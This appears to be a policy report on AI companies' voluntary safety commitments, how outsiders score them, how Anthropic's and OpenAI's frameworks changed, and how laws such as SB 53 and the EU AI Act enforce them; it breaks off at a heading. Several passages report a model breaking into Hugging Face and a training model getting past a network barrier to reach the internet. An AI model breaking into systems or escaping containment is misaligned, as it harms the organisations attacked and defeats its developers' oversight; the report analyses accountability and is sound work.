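Rivals have also used technical cooperation to do less for the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Large AI developers could similarly agree on a low standard and call it best practice, or on an expensive one that small competitors can't meet.

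The antitrust objection is weaker against most everyday cooperation on safety. Companies that warn one another about a vulnerability or develop a common test do not limit what anyone may sell, and courts would normally weigh the benefits. Companies can also make their promises separately and leave the checking to an independent body. This would also help with enforcement, because antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that members of an industry can impose on one another, as King and Lenox note.

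For riskier agreements, companies can ask the government for protection. The Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, though a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. Informal approval offers even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. Clayton's permission alone would probably not protect a self-regulatory organisation either.

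Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage companies from making agreements that might well survive in court. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the federal government was planning, then closed the case a few months later without action. AI companies may face a similar risk, although antitrust is also a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to cooperate. It is a serious objection to a joint pause or a shared limit on releases, but a poor reason not to tell a rival about a dangerous fault.

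### Choosing promises that companies can keep

Drafters should start with the wording, because nobody can tell when a company has broken a vague promise. A promise to "manage risks effectively" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. If a company instead promises to test every new model for hacking ability before anyone outside the company uses it, and to publish the date of the test, an auditor can check whether it did both.

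Employees can often see a breach before auditors do. CSET proposes a secure line for employees to report to a government body when a company's actions do not match its commitments, with legal protection against retaliation. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, so they may not protect an employee who reports a broken voluntary promise. CSET also wants legal protection for outside researchers, who risk losing their accounts if they test a model in ways the developer dislikes.

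Someone other than the members should decide the consequences of a breach. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King observes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and usually have impartial checks. They also have a forum for changing the rules, which AI companies would need more than most. For AI, the checker could give a company a short time to correct a failure before publishing it or referring it to a regulator, and an insurer could charge the company more. Short and Toffel's results suggest agreeing on these consequences after companies have joined willingly, rather than using threats to get them to sign.

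To make each company more confident that its rivals will keep a commitment, companies can all adopt it on the same day and have the same outsider confirm that each has complied. They should also promise to give, say, 90 days' notice before weakening it. Without a notice period, a company can change its policy on the morning it releases a model, and its rivals know that. A notice period would give rivals time to object or prepare, and would make a sudden exit a breach in itself. Each company should make this promise to the public or the government, because a private agreement with its competitors would invite an antitrust claim.

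Promises also differ in how much a company gives up by keeping them. Suppose each developer promises that if its model breaks into an organization's systems, the developer will call that organization within 24 hours of finding out. The call would mainly be embarrassing, and the developer would lose few customers to a rival that didn't make the same call. If c is 10 and g is close to zero, a one-in-five chance of detection is enough in the example to give the developer a reason to keep the promise (0.2 × 80 = 16). Both c and g are much larger for a promise to delay a profitable model for six months. A voluntary commitment may be enough for the phone call, but the delay probably needs a law that applies to every competitor.

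## Checking whether AI companies have kept their commitments

A company can easily keep a promise to telephone a hacked organization within 24 hours, and outsiders can check whether it did. Most of what AI companies have promised is harder to check, because outsiders have no right to enter a developer's offices or read its internal messages. They usually have to judge from what the company chooses to publish.

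### Turning a promise into a score

A checker splits the commitment into yes-or-no questions that anyone could answer, decides what counts as evidence, and scores each answer. The checker also needs a rule for questions on which the company has published nothing. Each of these choices can change the result.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest example. It scores companies on promises that the Biden White House collected from July 2023 onwards. In one of them, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company got the point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, passed. Many more would probably have passed if they had only needed to have a team.

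The study scored each company only on what it had published itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. This is fair in that every company controls its own score, but it also lets companies choose what the scorers see. A company that published nothing about a commitment scored zero on it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero means only that the scorers found no adequate proof, and the company may still have kept its promise.

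Scores would be more informative if they separated items a company has not kept from items it publishes nothing about. Suppose a company proves that it has kept 15 of 30 items, its own documents show that it has not kept three, and it publishes nothing about the other 12. Its true compliance is somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. A single score of 50 per cent does not show that the company could settle most of the doubt by publishing more.

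Public evidence can understate how well companies have kept their commitments. A company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret, because the details would help thieves, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Companies also remove old documents from their websites or keep them several pages deep, where they are hard to find.

Public evidence can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undercut them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A published policy may also differ from what staff do. OpenAI had long monitored some of its internal work for dangerous behaviour, and its documents in spring 2026 showed a monitoring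 programme. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, research social risks, and use AI for large problems such as climate change. The companies meant to keep all eight commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not cancel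 them.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 items, which gave 480 marks for the 16 companies. Two people marked every item independently and agreed on 363 marks, or 76 per cent. Since roughly half of the final marks were positive, two people who gave positive marks to a random half of the items would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 marks until they agreed. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, so even careful scorers had to decide partly for themselves what the companies had promised.

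The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 items (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only about five months before the scorers stopped collecting evidence.

| Item | Companies that showed they had done it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
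| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Test for every danger named in the commitment | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

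The companies did best on commitments that suited them commercially or took little effort. For example, a report on what a model can do also advertises the model. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the American AI institute, although the scorers found no proof that members shared information about risks there.

Of the eight commitments, companies best kept the one to label AI-generated content, averaging 92 per cent. But half the companies made no image or audio models and mostly passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

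The worst-kept commitment was protecting model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The average is 17 per cent in the study's summary and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Secrecy explains some of the zeros, and a few of these companies hardly develop models of their own. Companies averaged 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. This is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it.

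The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other companies. This looks much better than the record of the chemical industry's programme, whose members polluted more than comparable firms. But King and Lenox measured emissions, while Wang's team measured published proof, which a large company with a policy department can produce more easily. The forum's members also include all but one of the companies that signed first, and Wang's team suggests that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments.

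The total score doesn't show how well a company addresses a particular danger. Each of the 30 items counts equally, and seven cover public reporting while three cover weight security. A company therefore gains more from thorough documentation than from guarding its models against theft.

The study can't show whether signing changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. It recommends that companies report, about six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment. OpenAI (2025) published a similar progress report on its Bletchley and Seoul promises before the Paris summit. Self-reports are weak evidence, but checkers can use them to identify claims to test.

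### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

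*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the companies that had published a framework and six that had not. Its table omits IBM and Samsung, which also signed the commitments.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Signed but had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
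| Signed but on neither list | IBM, Samsung |

Whether a company was late can depend on whether a draft counts as a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the summit or as it opened. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the summit began, and the final version that August, so it was six months late if the draft doesn't count. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never signed and have no framework. They broke no promise, so a count of broken promises can make them look better than a company that promised something difficult and partly delivered it.

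Checking what the frameworks contain takes more work. Stelling and most of her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The team scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

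The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and G42 at 24. Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions that others already have.

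OpenAI's 33 per cent here does not conflict with its 83 per cent on the White House commitments, because the earlier score was based on whether a company could show that it had done what it promised. Stelling and colleagues instead scored how much a company had promised on paper, compared with what mature industries do. They did not check whether it followed its framework, and they warn that a company with good practices but little documentation would score badly.

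Some gaps in the companies' frameworks make later checks impossible. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, so nobody can prove that it accepted too much. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and if all of them do this, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment.

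The study also compared versions over time and found that some revisions had weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. The clearest case again involves xAI, which dropped its draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. In July 2025, the month before the final version, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. It also released the model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. Someone who read only the final version would learn about the missing results but not about the dropped thresholds.

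A fixed list of topics makes it easier to compare versions of a company's safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides a suitable list. It covers topics including the conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, accountability, and how a company updates its policy. The conditions for halting are the best place to start, because a clause can get weaker even as the policy gets longer.

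### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and set out the safeguards required for each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

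The second version, published in October 2024, added a wider exception that let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 2.2, published in May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders the company had to protect its model weights from. About a week later, Anthropic released the first model those security rules applied to.

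Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model, but only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over its competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

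Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful company paused, less careful companies would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. When it wrote the first policy, it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but governments had moved more slowly than it expected. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements without a government's help.

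Critics replied that the promise now lapsed when it was most needed, because a company in a close race is more tempted to release too early than one with enough of a lead to wait. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change was understandable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

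The disagreement depends largely on what one company would achieve by pausing alone. If rivals would release an equally dangerous model within weeks, a pause would add little safety, and the company would lose much of its influence. But the old promise also gave other developers some assurance that they could hold back without losing to Anthropic. A promise to pause only when Anthropic has a lead gives close rivals no such assurance. Every other developer could also make Anthropic's argument, and if they all accepted it, none of them would pause.

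Anthropic was at least open about the change, which is better than leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to honour. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy under which the company may continue because a rival is close. Anthropic could argue that it has not crossed its thresholds, which it set itself.

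### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

Under its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI scored a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. It could release the model only if the score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if the score was high or below.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges a model's abilities first and its safeguards separately. The company will not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have adequate safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees them.

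That version also added a clause on rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is better than an unconditional exception, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

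In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearer than the first and better at addressing the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company. But the new version did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so ailabwatch concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment." It also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of severe risk.

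In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to the framework, the two documents together describe the company's practices, and the older one covers cases where OpenAI goes beyond what the law requires. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone checking a promise must therefore find out which document contains it before asking whether it is enforceable.

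On 18 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI proposed to require one before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

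No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by December. OpenAI has described its new practices in separate posts that leave it some freedom. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group of senior staff who oversee the framework, which leaves open whether the group has to see a decision at all.

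It is also unclear who was carrying out the framework that summer. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and the company's reply that the team still existed. An outsider can't settle this without knowing who works there and what they are allowed to stop.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported several pauses and delays, which are the best evidence so far of what makes a company slow down. In each case, a written commitment may have required the company to act, an incident may have forced it to, or managers may have chosen to.

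| Action | Did a published commitment require it? | Did an incident prompt it? | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | Only in part | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in | Its scope and length |
| OpenAI suspends some work on its Astra model from 7 August and delays parts of its release | Largely, through the rule on Critical models | Partly | To act before the rating was certain |
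| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run until 28 August | Partly | Partly | What evidence to demand before restarting |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | No clear clause | Yes, an escape on 20 September | Its scope and length |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Unclear | That the model needed more time |
| Anthropic delays the first stage of training for new models by six weeks | None apparent | No, according to the company | Apparently everything |

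Astra is the only case in which a company's actions clearly followed from a published rule. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads then stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model reaches the threshold, so the company acted earlier than a strict reading required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

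Even here, the rule required adequate safeguards but let the company decide how long to delay. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it announced the Critical rating, after putting new security requirements in place. The restart may well have complied with the framework, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them, and the public has only the company's account.

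The incidents led OpenAI to act faster than the rules did. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using the internet in its research systems, then reviewed the work case by case. The 11-day halt began when a model in training got past a network barrier and reached the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. No published clause clearly required OpenAI to stop all training of its best models in either case.

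GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI says it held the model back because it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". If those standards are the ones in the 2025 framework, OpenAI was following a written commitment. If they are newer internal rules, managers could have set them aside without breaking any public promise.

Anthropic's delay complicates both sides' arguments about its policy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company's statement that it decided on the delay independently of any safety incident. Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so a company can wait without such a promise. But Anthropic published no clear condition for the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether six weeks was long enough or whether the company would delay again.

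OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20 per cent. InfoCom reports that OpenAI regards its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In the simple model of company incentives, a company that doubts whether its rivals are applying comparable standards has a reason to break its promises. OpenAI may have paused anyway because a second break-in so soon after the first would have harmed it far more than a few weeks' delay. If so, its caution could fade as people forget the first break-in.

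On this evidence, written commitments did less to start the pauses than incidents and managers did. The commitments still had some effect, since the Critical rating gave OpenAI's staff an agreed reason to demand stronger safeguards before anyone had used Astra to cause harm. The record is one-sided, because companies announce the pauses they make but seldom the ones they consider and reject.

### A pledge and what came of it

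In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a first trial: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The promise was specific enough to check against the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

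These powers are useful, but they give less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to report from coming forward.

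OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. By early December the programme was only a few weeks old, too new for a firm judgement. So far, OpenAI seems to have partly kept the promise, and the terms of the next phase will show whether the limits were temporary.

### Telling a revision from a retreat

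Safety policies soon become outdated, so changing one is not in itself a breach. Four questions help to distinguish a justified revision from a retreat from the company's commitments. Did the company give notice before the change took effect? Did it give a reason for each clause it weakened? Does the new text protect the public as well as the old one did? Did anyone outside the company review the change beforehand?

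The question about protection is the most important and takes the most work to answer. A checker can list situations in which the old policy would have required the company to stop, then check whether the new one would too. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and its safeguards are not ready. If its rivals are a year behind, Anthropic should delay under both the 2023 policy and version 3.0. If a rival is only a month behind, the 2023 policy still requires a pause, but version 3.0 probably does not. The public may learn more about the model from the risk reports under version 3.0, but those reports would not stop the company from continuing.

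| Question | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | OpenAI, second framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None apparent | None apparent |
| Stated reason | Detailed, but largely about rivals and slow governments | Given for the document as a whole |
| Equivalent protection | Weaker when a rival is close | Stronger on misbehaving models inside the company, weaker on persuasion and if a rival lowers its standards |
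| Outside review | At least one outside expert saw a draft | None apparent before publication |

By this test, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, though it explained the change well and improved its reporting. OpenAI's revision was mixed, and much depends on whether OpenAI ever uses the clause on rivals.

Sometimes a company is right to lower its protection. If careful tests show that a model gives terrorists no real help, an expensive safeguard against that danger may be unnecessary. The company should then justify the change with evidence about the danger that other experts can examine. It may be sincere in citing what competitors are doing, but that doesn't reduce the danger. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no log of its changes. A log that set each old clause beside its replacement would take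 a company perhaps a few days to write.

Outside reviewers matter most when the company and its critics disagree about whether the protection is equivalent. They need to see the draft early enough to change it and be free to publish their objections. A reviewer the company consults in confidence a week before publication can do little more than correct mistakes.

Outsiders can use the test on OpenAI's next framework. The current one requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. The new framework should keep that rule or replace it with one at least as strict. It should also specify whether staff must finish a safety case before a large training run or only aim to, and who can stop the run if the case is weak. If OpenAI publishes the new framework on the day it takes effect, without listing what it removed, outsiders should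 compare the two versions themselves before accepting the company's description of the change.

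## Making voluntary commitments enforceable

An outsider can compare two versions of a safety policy and show that a company has weakened a promise, but only someone with legal power over the company can make it restore the promise. A promise can become a duty through a law that makes companies publish and follow a safety framework, a compulsory audit, an official code of practice, a contract, or the law against deceiving consumers. These routes differ mainly in who can act on a breach and how much the company could lose.

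### From promise to duty

In the most common kind of law, the legislature requires each large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The company chooses most of the content, but breaking its own framework becomes a violation of the law. Legislators don't have to settle technical questions whose answers may change within a year, but a company with a weak framework can easily comply.

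In a compulsory audit, an auditor reads a company's internal records and reports whether the company did what its framework promised. Khan (2026), in a markup of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that the yearly audit OpenAI suggests would test only whether a developer followed its own framework. It would not cover whether the developer's public report was complete or whether the developer had good reason to redact parts of it. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them.

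Regulators and experts write a code of practice to explain what a general legal duty means in daily work. Companies don't have to sign the code, but they have a reason to, because they can then use it as evidence that they comply with the law. Companies that refuse still have the same duty and must prove compliance some other way.

A customer can also write a promise into a contract. OpenAI has proposed that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government computers unless the systems have gone through a recognized safety evaluation. If a supplier knowingly lied about meeting such a condition, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for three times its loss. An employee who knew of the lie could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used this law against contractors that misstated how well they protected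 their computer systems. Agencies can often add such a condition without a new statute, but they can drop it just as easily, and it doesn't bind developers that don't want government contracts.

### State and European laws

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one part deals with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

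| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same group | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
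| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Unlike its two American counterparts, Illinois' SB 315 required third-party audits as of June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

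California's legislature weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the $10 million maximum penalty, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The narrower definition matters for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says a developer must report a loss of control if it results in injury or major property damage. Nobody appears to have been hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the incident as a loss of control. It might still have to be reported under the category for models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours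 if people are in imminent danger.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations, and it requires companies to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties. A company that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, two things that were often missing from earlier revisions.

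The safety chapter of the European code of practice, published in July 2025, asks signatories to write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, review it at least once a year and record each change in a log. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days, for major damage to critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the EU's AI Act.

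### Enforcement up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by early December 2026, but it was too early to conclude much from that. New York's law had not taken effect, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and California's law had been in force for eleven months.

The nearest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as having High capability in hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. The Attorney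 General does not seem to have taken any public action. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, so enforcement depends heavily on how a framework is worded.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents that developers have disclosed, according to ZwillGen. The reports will combine and anonymize the cases, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whose models were involved. A count of zero after a year like 2026 would suggest that the definition is too narrow or that companies are not reporting. It would also be worrying if nobody in the Attorney General's office could read a technical framework.

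### Treating a broken pledge as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a broken promise without a new law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the agency has long applied it to companies that broke their own privacy policies. The FTC must prove that the company made a claim or omission that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anybody lost money.

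Suppose a developer promises on its website to test every model for hacking ability before release, then releases one untested. The FTC could demand the developer's internal records, which no outside scorer can do, and use them to prove the claim false. It would be harder to prove that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. The agency presumes that explicit claims are material, but the developer could answer that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and never open the safety policy. That argument would be less convincing if the developer's sales staff had sent the policy to banks and hospitals.

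A promise about future conduct is even harder to enforce, because a company that sincerely says it will pause under certain conditions is not making a false statement. If it later changes its mind, it can publish a new policy before acting, as Anthropic did. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company plainly failed to do something specific it had promised while the promise was still in force. One possible example is xAI's release of Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised, though xAI could reply that its framework was only a draft at the time.

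The usual remedy for a first offence under Section 5 is weak. The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers directly through the courts. The company typically agrees not to mislead people again, in a settlement that often lasts 20 years. If it breaks the settlement, the FTC can seek a civil penalty. Facebook paid nothing to settle the FTC's privacy charges in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the terms.

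Facebook's settlement with the FTC required outside privacy assessments every two years, and a similar settlement with an AI developer would make its voluntary policy binding and subject to audit. But the developer would have to break a promise first, and the FTC would have to notice and decide to act. State attorneys general can use their own consumer laws, some of which allow penalties for a first offence. California's law allows up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up to a large sum if a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation.

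### Whether companies promise less when promises bind

A law that punishes a company for breaking its framework also gives the company a reason to promise less in it. A lawyer would probably advise replacing "we will" with "we may", removing numbers and leaving out anything the company is not sure it can do. If every company took this advice, the public could be worse off than it was with voluntary commitments, even though the new ones would be enforceable.

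Frameworks published since SB 53 give this objection some support, but the most obvious example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, probably doesn't. That version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and took effect less than eight weeks after the law did. But Anthropic had already published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with the law, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Because the promise was in the voluntary policy, fear of a California penalty is an unlikely reason for dropping it. Several other retreats, including xAI's removal of its draft thresholds and OpenAI's clause on rivals, came before SB 53 took effect.

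Splitting the commitments between two documents is the more telling change, and OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. Each company now has one document that a regulator can enforce and another that the company can rewrite with less legal risk. A company can be honest about this and still put its boldest promises in the less binding document. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may cover that document too, but nobody has tested this in court.

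Supporters of these laws can reply that a legal minimum limits how far frameworks can weaken. Before 2026 a developer could withdraw its framework, and six companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published one. A large developer covered by SB 53 must now have a framework, follow it and explain changes to it. Because its American rivals have the same duty, it also loses less business by complying.

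California's minimum requirements specify which subjects a framework must address but not how strict it must be, so a company can still raise its danger thresholds if it publishes a justification. The penalty is also small. The table adds the maximum legal penalty to the $80 million that a detected breach cost the company in the earlier example, and keeps everything else the same.

| Penalty added to the example | Amount | How likely the rival must be to comply |
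|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 79.5% |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | Makes no difference |
| EU, 3 per cent of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | Makes no difference |

A California penalty barely changes the decision, while a daily penalty would determine it after 160 days. These are maximum penalties, and real fines are usually lower, though a prosecutor might count several violations in one episode. Even so, judging by these figures, SB 53 seems to work mainly by forcing disclosure, and companies seem to comply more to avoid embarrassment than to avoid a million-dollar fine.

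The law could set firm minimums for commitments that are easy to define, such as test dates, incident reports and notice of changes. To make it less legally risky for companies to promise more than these minimums, it could reduce the penalty for a company that does so and promptly admits falling short.

### The FRONTIER Act

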